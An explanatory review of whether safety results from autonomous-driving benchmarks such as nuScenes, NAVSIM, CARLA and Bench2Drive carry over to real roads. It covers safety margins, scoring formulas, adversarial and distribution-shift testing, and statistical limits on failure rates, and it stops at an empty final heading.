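# Do Safety Margins Measured in Autonomous-Driving Tests Hold on the Road? Distribution Shift, Adversarial Perturbation and the Limits of Benchmarks

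## Safety margins, stress tests and the benchmarks in common use

An automated vehicle uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake without continuous control by a human driver. Its developers need to know how safe the software is before it drives among the public, and road trials alone cannot tell them. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes such trials as costly, risky and impossible to reproduce. Most published safety results therefore come from substitutes. Some researchers compare a system's plans with recordings of human driving, and others let the system drive a simulated car through a simulated town. A benchmark is a standard collection of such recordings or routes with a fixed scoring rule.

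A benchmark score measures how well a system drives under the benchmark's own conditions. Whether the system would also cope on the road depends partly on its safety margin in the test and on how quickly that margin shrinks as conditions get worse. Stress tests deliberately worsen conditions to measure both.

### A safety margin in metres

A safety margin is how far a vehicle's behaviour stays from failure, for example the metres left after stopping or the seconds left before a collision. Take a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that detects a stopped vehicle 40 m ahead. It reacts in 0.5 s and then brakes at a steady 6 m/s². The margin is the gap, minus the distance covered while reacting, minus the distance covered while braking:

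margin = gap − speed × reaction time − speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The car travels 7.5 m before the brakes engage and another 225/12 = 18.75 m before it stops, which leaves a margin of 13.75 m. In a second case, the road is wet and the same car can brake at only 3 m/s². In a third, the road is dry but the software detects the vehicle one second later, as might happen if someone had tampered with the vehicle's appearance to confuse it.

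| Case | Reacting | Braking | Margin | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, prompt detection | 7.5 m | 18.75 m | 13.75 m | no impact |
| Wet road | 7.5 m | 37.5 m | −5 m | 5.5 m/s |
| Detection one second late | 22.5 m | 18.75 m | −1.25 m | 3.9 m/s |
| Wet road and late detection | 22.5 m | 37.5 m | −20 m | 11 m/s |

Either change alone is enough to cause a collision. At this speed, about 0.9 s of extra delay would use up the original 13.75 m margin, as would a drop in braking from 6 to roughly 3.5 m/s². A test record containing only "no collision" would be the same for a car that stops with 13.75 m to spare and one that brakes at 3.5 m/s² and stops with 36 cm to spare.

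### How the systems work and how researchers test them

Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a modular pipeline. Perception software locates other road users, prediction software estimates where they will go, planning software chooses a path, and control software turns the path into steering and braking. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find this division attractive because each module has a clear objective and fails in fairly interpretable ways. The weakness is in how the modules connect, since engineers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning.

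An end-to-end driving model is a learned model that maps sensor data to a planned path or to steering and speed commands. Many current models keep some internal structure, such as a map of the scene from above, as Guan and colleagues explain. They are still called end-to-end because their designers train the parts around the final driving behaviour. If a car with a modular system brakes a second late, an engineer can look up when the detector first registered the obstacle. An end-to-end model may not produce such a record, in which case the car's motion may be the only evidence of what went wrong.

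There are two basic ways to test either design. An open-loop test scores planned motion against a recording, so the plan never affects the system's next input. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions move the vehicle and so change its next input. Suppose a system steers slightly too far left in every plan. In an open-loop test, the next image still comes from where the human driver went, so the errors don't accumulate. In a closed-loop test, the next image comes from further left, and the errors can add up until the car leaves its lane. Open-loop tests are popular because they are cheap and repeatable, but their traditional measure, the average distance between the planned path and the human's, has proved a poor guide to driving quality.

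Even in a closed-loop test, where the tested car can move freely, the other road users may follow recorded movements and not react to it.

### What can change after the test

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it later operates in. Tests are in-distribution when their situations are of the same kinds as those in the training data. The generalization gap is the drop in score from in-distribution tests to matched tests under shift. The obvious shifts are changes in the surroundings, such as rain, darkness, an unfamiliar city or traffic on the other side of the road.

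A car can also cause a distribution shift through its own errors, even when the weather and the town match the training data. Many driving models learn by imitating people, who rarely drift half a metre towards the kerb. Once a model makes that error, it faces a view of the road that its training data hardly contain, and its next plan is likely to be worse. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) calls this compounding of errors "covariate shift".

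The remaining kind of change is an adversarial perturbation, which someone makes to the input or surroundings on purpose to make the system fail. Judging one requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants to cause. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that have the intended effect. This number means little unless the researchers state the level at which they measured it, such as single images or the whole vehicle. If the stopping car in the earlier example has a camera that delivers ten images a second and a detector that needs only one good image, hiding the stopped vehicle in a single image delays detection by 0.1 s and reduces the margin by 1.5 m. An attacker would have to hide it in ten images in a row to cause a collision. An attack that succeeds on 90% of single images, scattered at random, could therefore fail against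 the whole vehicle most of the time.

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. Its operational profile is how often each situation occurs in actual use. A test may cover the whole design domain and still have the wrong profile, for instance if half of its scenes contain roadworks. Simulated tests also have a reality gap, the difference between what a simulation shows and what happens in the corresponding real situation.

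### Recorded driving: nuScenes, nuPlan and NAVSIM

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues recorded the *nuScenes* dataset (2019) in Boston and Singapore with two cars. It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, about five and a half hours, from six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Of the annotated frames, 19.4% show rain and 11.6% show night. The team designed its official scores for detecting and tracking objects. Other groups later used the recordings to score planned paths, each with its own code, and *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper behind a later benchmark, reports that this led to inconsistent measurements. It also reports that about 75% of nuScenes is trivial straight driving. Because the scenes are recordings, other road users cannot react to the tested system. The nuScenes team also selected the scenes by hand for being interesting, so a system's failure rate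 on them does not estimate its failure rate in ordinary traffic.

nuPlan is much larger, with 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Karnchanachari and colleagues left out heavy rain and night because these would have degraded the automatic labelling of objects. The benchmark turns recordings into simulations that last 15 seconds, according to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), and it has three scores: open-loop, closed-loop with replayed traffic, and closed-loop with reactive traffic. The planner under test normally receives the positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images, which rules out any test of late detection by a camera. A slippery road is out of reach too, because the standard simulation moves the car with equations for position and heading that have no term for tyre grip.

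In nuPlan's reactive test, vehicles follow the centre of their lane and react only by adjusting their speed, using a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. *nuPlan-R* (2025), which replaces them with learned traffic, shows that such vehicles cannot edge sideways around a conflict and sometimes force their way through a junction where a human driver would yield. Pedestrians and cyclists never react, because the designers judged their behaviour too hard to model and replay it from the recording.

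NAVSIM uses a reduced copy of nuPlan with the sensor data restored. The tested system receives real camera images, and lidar data if it uses lidar, and plans a single path for the next four seconds. A controller then drives a simulated car along that path while all other road users repeat their recorded motion. The developers removed easy scenes, defined as those where holding speed and direction constant scores above 0.8 out of 1, leaving 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples. By the definitions above, this is an open-loop test because the system receives no new images as the simulated car moves. However, *FlowR2A* (2026) calls the same procedure closed-loop log-replay simulation.

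Cao and colleagues extended the benchmark in NAVSIM v2. Other vehicles now react according to the Intelligent Driver Model, though pedestrians still do not react. After scoring the system's first plan, the test presents computer-generated views from positions around the point where the human driver ended up, as far as 2 m to either side. It scores the system's new plan from each position, giving the most weight to those nearest the end of the first plan. This gives some information about how the system recovers from errors without a full closed-loop simulation. The recoveries are mild, however, because the procedure discards starting positions that already involve a collision or lie off the road.

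### Simulated driving: CARLA and Bench2Drive

CARLA is an open-source simulator with virtual towns, adjustable weather and a choice of sensors. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced it in *CARLA* (2017), which compared one modular pipeline with two end-to-end models. Tests in CARLA are closed-loop. According to CARLA, systems on its public leaderboard must follow set routes through cities, suburbs, countryside and freeways, in conditions that include rain, fog and night. Simulated road users can respond to the car, and some act on cue. In one situation, a pedestrian or cyclist emerges from behind an object just as the car comes close.

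The leaderboard's routes are 7 to 10 km long, and at first they were so hard that entries scored below 10 points out of 100. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) responded with *Bench2Drive*, a benchmark of 220 routes of about 150 m, each built around one traffic situation. It covers 44 situations, such as a car cutting in or a door opening, with five routes for each in different towns and weather. The official training data contain the same 44 situations. The benchmark's two main measures are CARLA's Driving Score and the Success Rate, which is the share of routes that the car finishes in time with no infraction.

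### The Driving Score

The Driving Score is the share of a route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, averaged over all routes:

Driving Score = average over routes of (R × P)

Here R is the percentage of the route completed and P starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. Two versions of P are in use. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies P by a factor: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, and 0.70 for running a red light. Bench2Drive uses these factors. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, P is 1 / (1 + the sum of the coefficients of all infractions), with coefficients of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object, and 0.40 for running a red light.

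| Run | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the route, no infraction | 90 | 90 |
| 90%, one red light | 90 × 0.7 = 63 | 90 / 1.4 = 64.3 |
| 90%, two red lights | 90 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 44.1 | 90 / 1.8 = 50 |
| Whole route, one pedestrian hit | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 100 / 2 = 50 |
| Half the route, no infraction | 50 | 50 |

The last two rows show how the score mixes safety with progress. A car that hits a pedestrian and continues to its destination gets the same 50 points as one that drives faultlessly to the halfway point and stops permanently.

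CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because it found that participants were gaining points by stopping early. Under version 2.0, a system that runs one red light in every tenth of the route would score 10.3 if it stopped after 30% of the distance and only 2.8 if it finished. Under version 2.1, it would score 13.6 for stopping at that point and 20 for finishing. The organisers advise against comparing results across the two versions.

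Bench2Drive results are not directly comparable if they were scored under different protocols. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe two, one of which leaves slow driving out of the Driving Score and relaxes the time limit. The Hydra-NeXt model scores 65.89 under the stricter protocol and 73.86 under the other.

### The PDM Score

The PDM Score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model, is NAVSIM's main measure. It combines five checks on the four-second path:

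PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is progress along the route, as a fraction of what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC (time-to-collision) is 0 if at any moment the car would hit something within a set time by holding its speed and direction, and 1 otherwise. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfort limits.

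A path that passes every check and makes 80% of the possible progress gets a PDM Score of (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92. A path that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision check by driving too close to others scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.58, the same as a path that makes no progress and is otherwise perfect. Any collision with a road user reduces the score to zero, so the PDM Score is at least stricter about crashes than the Driving Score.

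The formula applies to single scenes. *ReactDrive* (2026) computes the score for each scene before averaging, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting dataset averages into the formula. For TransFuser, one of the models that *NAVSIM* evaluates, the averaged components give 80.1 on a scale of 100, while the actual score is 84.0. The averages give a lower result because a bad path often fails several checks in the same scene, and they count each failure separately even though one can be enough to reduce the scene's score to zero.

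Two models in the results that Wang and colleagues collected show how the PDM Score combines safety and progress. SparseDriveV2 scores 92.0 and SafeDrive 91.6, yet SparseDriveV2 lost three times as many points on the collision check (1.5 against 0.5) and did worse on time-to-collision. It ranks higher because it made more progress. The gap is much larger on Bench2Drive, where SparseDriveV2 has a Driving Score of 89.15 and SafeDrive has 66.77. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's result to penalties for slow driving and timeouts. The slow-driving explanation is doubtful, since they say they used the protocol that excludes slow driving from the Driving Score.

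Comparisons with human drivers need similar care. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a PDM Score of 94.6 for its best model, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. The human score includes perfect marks for collisions, road boundaries and time-to-collision, but NAVSIM's developers had removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, partly to get rid of faulty labels. Failing any one of those three checks caps a scene's score at 0.58, so the perfect marks result from the filtering and don't measure how safely people drive. The human drivers lost points almost entirely on progress.

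### Near misses in the two scores

Neither score measures how close a successful run came to failure. In the earlier example, one car brakes at 6 m/s², and the other brakes at 3.5 m/s² and stops 36 cm short of a collision. The first car's time-to-collision never falls below about 2.1 s, while the second's drops to about half a second. Both cars get full marks because the Driving Score has no term for near misses.

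The PDM Score does better, because its time-to-collision check separates the two cars if the limit lies between those values. But the check records only a pass or a fail, so a car that clears the limit by a hundredth of a second gets the same mark as one that clears it by two seconds. The simulation also lasts only four seconds. Braking at 3.4 m/s², the car would hit the stopped vehicle about 4.3 s after detecting it, when the simulation is already over, so only the time-to-collision check could reveal the problem.

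A published average of 95 on the time-to-collision check means that 95% of scenes passed, but not by how much. The sample results file in CARLA's evaluation criteria lists infractions, scores, route length and duration, but not the smallest gap to another road user. Researchers must record distances and speeds themselves to work out how much delay or lost grip a successful run could have tolerated.

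## What published studies test and what they leave out

Few studies record safety margins, at least in the one part of the literature where someone has counted. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) maps 235 studies that measure the reality gap or try to reduce it. By its lists, 17 of them recorded a time to collision, a similar time gap, a near miss or the spacing between vehicles, and only five of those 17 used a full-size vehicle.

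Nobody appears to have surveyed research on automated driving as a whole. Each existing survey covers one branch, and its counts depend on its rules for selecting studies.

### The 235 studies on the reality gap

In May 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed literature, for English-language papers from 2018 onward that combined terms for automated driving, testing and the relation between simulation and reality. The search returned 4,195 publications, of which 3,186 came from venues with verifiable peer review. Three reviewers then discarded 2,899 as irrelevant and 52 as surveys, which left 235. In the main round, one reviewer screened each paper and all three discussed only the doubtful ones, so another team might have selected a somewhat different set.

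The reviewers chose these 235 studies because they address the reality gap, so the sample does not represent all driving research. An ordinary paper that proposes a new planner and reports its nuScenes score would not have qualified. If anything, the researchers who wrote the chosen studies should be more alert than most to whether their results carry over to the road.

CARLA is the most common simulator in this group, with 45 studies (19%), and the next two, IPG CarMaker and Unity, have 16 each. Ten studies use nuScenes, fewer than the 18 that use KITTI, another set of recorded drives. Only 37 of the 235 tested a complete driving system, and just eight of those systems were end-to-end. The mapping sorts most of the measurements into four families:

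| Family | Examples | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perception | detection accuracy, image similarity | 107 |
| Driving behaviour | speed, distance between two paths | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | acceleration, steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | collisions, time to collision | 34 |

Twenty-six of the 34 studies with safety outcomes report a collision rate. Sixty-one of the 235 studies report metrics from more than one family, and three report metrics from all four.

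The overlap matters because an error in one family can cause an error in the next. Suppose a simulated camera image is so clean that the software detects a stopped car 0.3 s sooner than it would on the road. At 15 m/s, the test overstates the safety margin by 4.5 m. A study that only compares simulated images with real ones might reveal the cleaner image but could not show how it affects the margin. Using two families of metrics doesn't guarantee that a study will show this effect either. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of the 61 studies traced a discrepancy from the sensor to the car's behaviour and on to the test result.

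### How much research relies on CARLA and nuScenes

In *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) reviewed 110 studies, selected from 1,673 search results, on corner cases, which are rare, high-risk driving situations. CARLA was again the most used simulator, with 21 studies (19%). Twelve used LGSVL, a simulator discontinued in 2022, so their results will be harder to repeat.

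*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The review included only papers that use the CARLA simulator, so it can't show CARLA's share of the field, but it does show that a sizeable literature relies on a single simulator. More than 80% of the papers use model-free methods, which learn directly from experience and often need a great deal of it. Few laboratories could collect that much with a real car. The review lists transfer to real vehicles and generalization to new environments among the open problems.

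CARLA is the most popular simulator in two branches of the literature, clearly ahead of the others, but only about a fifth of the studies in each branch use it. Papers that propose new end-to-end driving models may well rely more heavily on CARLA and nuScenes, but none of these surveys covers such papers as a group.

Easy scenes in a popular dataset can hide large differences between planners. Citing an earlier analysis, *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that straight driving also makes up 75% of the nuScenes validation set, the portion kept out of training for evaluating models, and that these scenes involve no interaction. Suppose two planners pass all of these scenes, but one fails 20% of the remaining scenes and the other fails 40%. Their overall pass rates are 95% and 90%, only five points apart, even though the second planner fails twice as often in the harder scenes.

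### Changed conditions and attacks

Shimanuki and colleagues also sorted the 110 corner-case studies by research gap:

- 11.6% address the realism of simulation
- 19% address adversarial and stress testing
- 24% address the testing of machine-learning components, including their response to distribution shifts and adversarial inputs
- 9% address the validation of whole systems

These percentages are hard to interpret because the review describes them inconsistently. Its text gives them as the share of studies that address each topic, but its table presents the same studies as ones whose authors point out a gap. Researchers can write that simulators need to be more realistic without testing whether they are.

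The share of studies that count as adversarial also depends on the definition. Elsewhere, the review classes 42% of the studies as "adversarial data generation", a category that includes many searches for extreme traffic situations. The share is therefore between a fifth and two fifths, depending on the definition used. The reviewers selected this literature for its interest in dangerous situations, so the share in ordinary driving research is presumably lower, but nobody seems to have counted it. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers report matched scores with and without a distribution shift either, and those scores are needed to measure a generalization gap.

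Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) conducted a narrower survey, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, of attacks on a learned component that made the vehicle itself fail, for instance by crashing or leaving its lane. They began with 9,748 search results from January 2017 to January 2024, filtered these by venue, title and abstract, and followed up citations, which gave them 50 papers to read in full. They kept 21, of which 18 concern cars and three concern drones.

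The drop from 50 papers to 21 is more informative than the overall rate of 21 out of 9,748, which means little because the search terms were very broad and the venue filter removed most of the results unread. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded papers that tried an attack only on a dataset, papers that reported a model's wrong outputs without saying what the vehicle then did, and papers on attacks against sensor hardware. They don't say how many papers each rule removed, but fewer than half of those that had looked relevant from their abstracts met the standard. Most of the 21 ran their attacks in simulators.

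### How engineers at one carmaker judged the research

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners who might use these methods, all at one unnamed carmaker (two of the four authors work at Volvo Cars). The practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing, and five of the practitioners rated the importance of each on a five-point scale. Two questions about end-to-end systems tied for first at 4.40: how the system's architecture should change the testing strategy, and how to argue that the testing is complete. The credibility of simulation came next at 4.20.

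The researchers then searched for papers on the top two questions and found 17 relevant ones among 1,389. Sixteen propose ways to generate critical scenarios, meaning situations likely to make the system fail. Only one deals with completeness, although the practitioners had rated that question just as highly.

The practitioners were most interested in realism. They doubted the value of altering individual pixels, because it was unclear whether a real camera would ever record such an image. An adversarial pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt seemed much more relevant to them, since they had seen clothing colours cause perception software to miss people. They also valued a method that constructs the hardest situations a car can still handle. They said differences between systems show up most clearly in those situations, which is a good argument for testing where the safety margin is small.

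Several methods would be difficult for the company to adopt. Many of its scenarios are recorded logs that engineers cannot freely modify, and some of the methods chain together several complicated tools. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods.

The practitioners all came from one company and were reacting to summaries presented in a workshop. They did not run the methods, so their opinions are evidence of what seems useful to engineers but can't establish which tests predict failures on the road.

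### Why researchers keep to the same benchmarks

Researchers rely on recordings and simulators largely because road tests are expensive and dangerous. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that road tests expose other people to the failures the testers are looking for. A simulator can run many copies of a hazardous scene in parallel. Attack researchers also use simulators because of legal limits on real tests, the freedom to alter the simulated environment, and the detailed logs, according to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues. The CARLA simulator is also convenient. Delavari and colleagues note that it supplies city maps, traffic lights and lane markings automatically, while Gazebo users have to build their scenes by hand.

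Comparability with earlier papers, rather than cost, probably explains why researchers choose the same recordings and simulators as one another. A new model's score means little unless older models have scores under the same rules, and two protocols for the same benchmark can give different scores, as on Bench2Drive. A laboratory that designs its own test has to rerun every competing model, so using the benchmark with the most published results usually takes the least work. This is an inference from the incentives, since none of these surveys asked researchers why they chose their benchmarks.

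There is still a good case for shared benchmarks. Of the 235 studies in the reality-gap mapping, 188 report no public code, data or other material. When researchers release so little, common routes and a fixed scoring rule may be the only way to compare their systems. Shared benchmarks also let groups without a test vehicle take part. The carmaker's engineers wanted more common ground between methods, and Shimanuki and colleagues list the lack of standard adversarial benchmarks as one of the field's problems. It therefore makes sense to add missing conditions to shared tests, because a separate test in every laboratory would make results even harder to compare.

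The pattern also arises because security researchers and planning researchers form partly separate communities. When Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues filtered their search results, they kept frequent venues with security-related words in their titles and added other prominent ones, evidently expecting to find attack papers there. Testing platforms are partly divided in the same way. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists PASS as covering attacks and perception but not planning, and ANTI-CARLA as covering planning but neither digital nor physical attacks. A third platform, SafeBench, covers both physical attacks and planning.

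### A framework that combines attacks, shifts and accidents

The same comparison lists eight earlier platforms and marks none of them as covering distribution shift. It comes from the paper that introduces SSAD, a competing framework, so it may slightly understate what the earlier platforms cover. A similar table for Safety2Drive, a later test design by some of the same researchers, marks nuScenes as having no environmental corruption, even though nuScenes includes rainy scenes. Such tables seem to count only conditions that a tester can add on purpose.

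SSAD combines adversarial attacks, natural shifts and accident scenarios, which studies usually test separately. Its attacks include small changes to nuScenes images, as well as patches and painted patterns on vehicles in CARLA. It simulates natural shifts by using software to add effects such as snow, fog, sensor noise and motion blur to ordinary driving data. Its accident scenarios include vehicles trained to provoke collisions with the tested car. It scores detectors separately from complete driving systems, which it evaluates on measures such as collision rate and route completion.

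On nuScenes, changes to the images reduced the average precision (a score out of 100) of the detector FCOS3D from 29.8 to between 2.6 and 8.3. The results in CARLA show why such tests need controls. An optimised patch on a car reduced the score of another detector, YOLOv5, from 99.8 to 16.5, but a patch with a random pattern reduced it to 24.3, so the optimisation accounted for only a small part of the drop. In a different virtual town, the score was 58.2 with the random patch and 37.2 with the optimised one. A random painted pattern, by contrast, left YOLOv5 at 98.2, while two optimised ones reduced its score to 56.2 and 62.5, so nearly all of that drop came from the optimisation.

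These scores all measure detection in individual images, so they do not show whether the car would have hit anything. SSAD's tests under natural shifts are also limited because they simulate rain and fog in software, and a camera may respond differently to real weather.

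## What a finite set of tests can prove about failure rates

A system that passes every test in a set may still fail the next one. The results can put a statistical upper limit on its failure rate if the tests are independent, each is a random draw from the kind of driving the limit is meant to cover, and the system stays the same throughout. Published driving tests rarely meet all three conditions, so the limits below are best cases.

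### Zero failures in N tests

Suppose a system fails each test with an unknown probability p. The chance that it passes N independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^N. By convention, the upper limit on p is the value at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

95% upper limit on p ≈ 3/N

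The true failure rate may be far below this limit, or even zero. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

For a perfect result on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/220, or about 1.4%, which is roughly one route in 70. Current systems are getting close to perfect scores. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), which adds a layer of control software to existing driving models, reports a Driving Score of 97.71. That is 2.29 points short of perfect per route, or about 504 points over 220 routes. Hitting a vehicle on an otherwise faultless route deducts 40 points, so the score is compatible with about a dozen collisions. Twelve failures in 220 tests would put the upper limit at nearly 9%.

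The routes are also not independent, since each of the 44 situations appears five times. If a fault makes a car fail all five versions of a situation or none of them, a perfect record contains only 44 separate results and the limit rises to 6.6%. For any single situation, the upper limit on the failure rate after five passes is 45%. The routes do not test the systems in unfamiliar places either. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes Bench2Drive as a kind of "training" benchmark because the systems have seen the test towns during training.

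A perfect record is even weaker evidence if the team tested several versions of its system. A system that fails 1.4% of routes has a 5% chance of passing all 220. If a team tested 20 versions with that failure rate and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed every route would be 64%.

### How many miles would match the human fatality rate

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, which worked out how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

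This test is also very hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as the human average would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage for fleets that do have failures:

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no failures | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
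|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, however rare they are. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles of driving. An 80% chance of detecting a real 5% improvement in the death rate requires 215 billion miles (last column). These numbers are optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known. Crashes and injuries are common enough for real fleets to yield useful rates, but death rates are much harder to measure.

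The same formula appears in ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the required distance is −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour, where α is the tolerated chance of passing a system that is not good enough. Setting α to 5% gives the 3/N rule. The developer must also argue that the test routes cover the relevant hazards, since millions of miles on one quiet motorway would satisfy the formula but provide little evidence about city driving.

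Twelve years is also far longer than any version of the software is likely to stay in use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) limits its reliability estimates to the period between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. Strictly, the count of test driving starts over after each such change.

### The probability of failure per scenario

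The 220 Bench2Drive routes total only 33 km, so their value has to come from concentrating on difficult situations. The failure rate on these routes is therefore not the rate on the road. To connect the two, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of failure per scenario as the chance that a vehicle fails in a scenario picked at random from its operational profile. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor chooses.

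Written as a formula, the probability θ is an average over all scenarios x:

θ = sum over x of Op(x) × I(x)

Op(x) is how often scenario x occurs in real driving, and I(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in it and 0 otherwise. For continuous quantities such as speed, the sum becomes an integral. If testers group the scenarios into types, θ is the sum over all types of each type's share of real driving multiplied by the chance of failure within that type.

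The table below applies this to an imaginary car with the same software throughout.

| Situation | Chance of failure | Share of benchmark | Share in quiet district | Share in busy district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following other traffic | 1 in 100,000 | one third | 97.9% | 97% |
| Another car cuts in | 1 in 1,000 | one third | 2% | 2% |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 1 in 50 | one third | 0.1% | 1% |
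| Failures per million scenarios | | 7,000 | 50 | 230 |

The benchmark's failure rate is 140 times that of the quiet district and 30 times that of the busy one, so it overstates the risk in both. It would understate the risk if it left out a common situation that the car handles badly. Ordinary following accounts for a fifth of all failures in the quiet district, even though the car hardly ever fails at it, because it makes up nearly all of the driving.

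Nobody knows the operational profile exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) infers it from limited data, so it gives a range for how well a set of tests matches real use. The probability of failure also does not distinguish a scraped bumper from a death if both count as failures. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) addresses this by multiplying each scenario's crash probability by the crash's severity and the scenario's frequency.

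### Finding faults and estimating risk

Scenario tests are suited to finding faults, because testers can choose difficult scenarios regardless of how often they occur. Estimating risk requires scenarios in their natural proportions, which ordinary driving supplies automatically. Zhao and colleagues liken scenario testing to debugging software and mileage to testing it for acceptance. They point out that even complete coverage of a list of scenarios leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage doesn't measure how often each situation arises.

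Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many of these may reduce the failure rate less than repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

Scenario tests might still seem the better way to find faults, but Zhao and colleagues show with a simple model that this isn't always so. A car has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q in a random scenario. Testers run t tests, and if they see the fault, they repair it perfectly. After mileage testing, the expected probability of failure is:

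q × (1 − q)^t

In scenario testing, the testers divide the same t tests equally among n types of scenario. If the fault affects only one type, and a test of that type triggers it with probability d, the expected probability of failure is:

q × (1 − d)^(t/n)

Suppose there are 44 types, 4,400 tests and a fault that appears in 1% of the scenarios of its type. The best method depends on how common that type is:

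| Share of real driving | Failures per million scenarios before repair | Mileage finds the fault | Scenario tests find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 4% | 63% |
| 20% | 2,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

When a fault is confined to one scenario type, scenario tests are better than random driving at finding it if that type makes up less than 1/44 of real driving, because they run the type more often than it occurs in traffic. If the type is more common than that, random driving does better, because scenario tests spend too many of their runs on other types. If the fault is spread evenly over all types, scenario tests do better only if they trigger it more often than random driving does.

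Faults that survive years of development are probably rare, because ordinary driving would have exposed more common ones. That favours scenario tests late in development, although each repair then removes little risk. The model also assumes that repairs never introduce new faults, which makes both methods look better than they are.

Testers can estimate risk from scenario tests by combining the failure rate for each scenario type with that type's share of real driving, but this takes many tests. According to a formula in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), measuring the success rate for one type to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 independent tests. For 44 types, that comes to about 32,500 tests, compared with the 220 in Bench2Drive.

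Some methods reduce this number by assuming that a passed test is evidence about similar cases. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) fits its scenarios to human driving data and lowers the estimated chance of a hidden failure as a car passes more tests of similar cases. It also sets the risk of "trivial" cases to zero, which saves a great deal of testing. But for the imaginary car in the quiet district, treating ordinary following as trivial would miss a fifth of the failures. The inference from similar cases is also weakest for learned systems that respond abruptly to small changes.

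### When the operational profile changes

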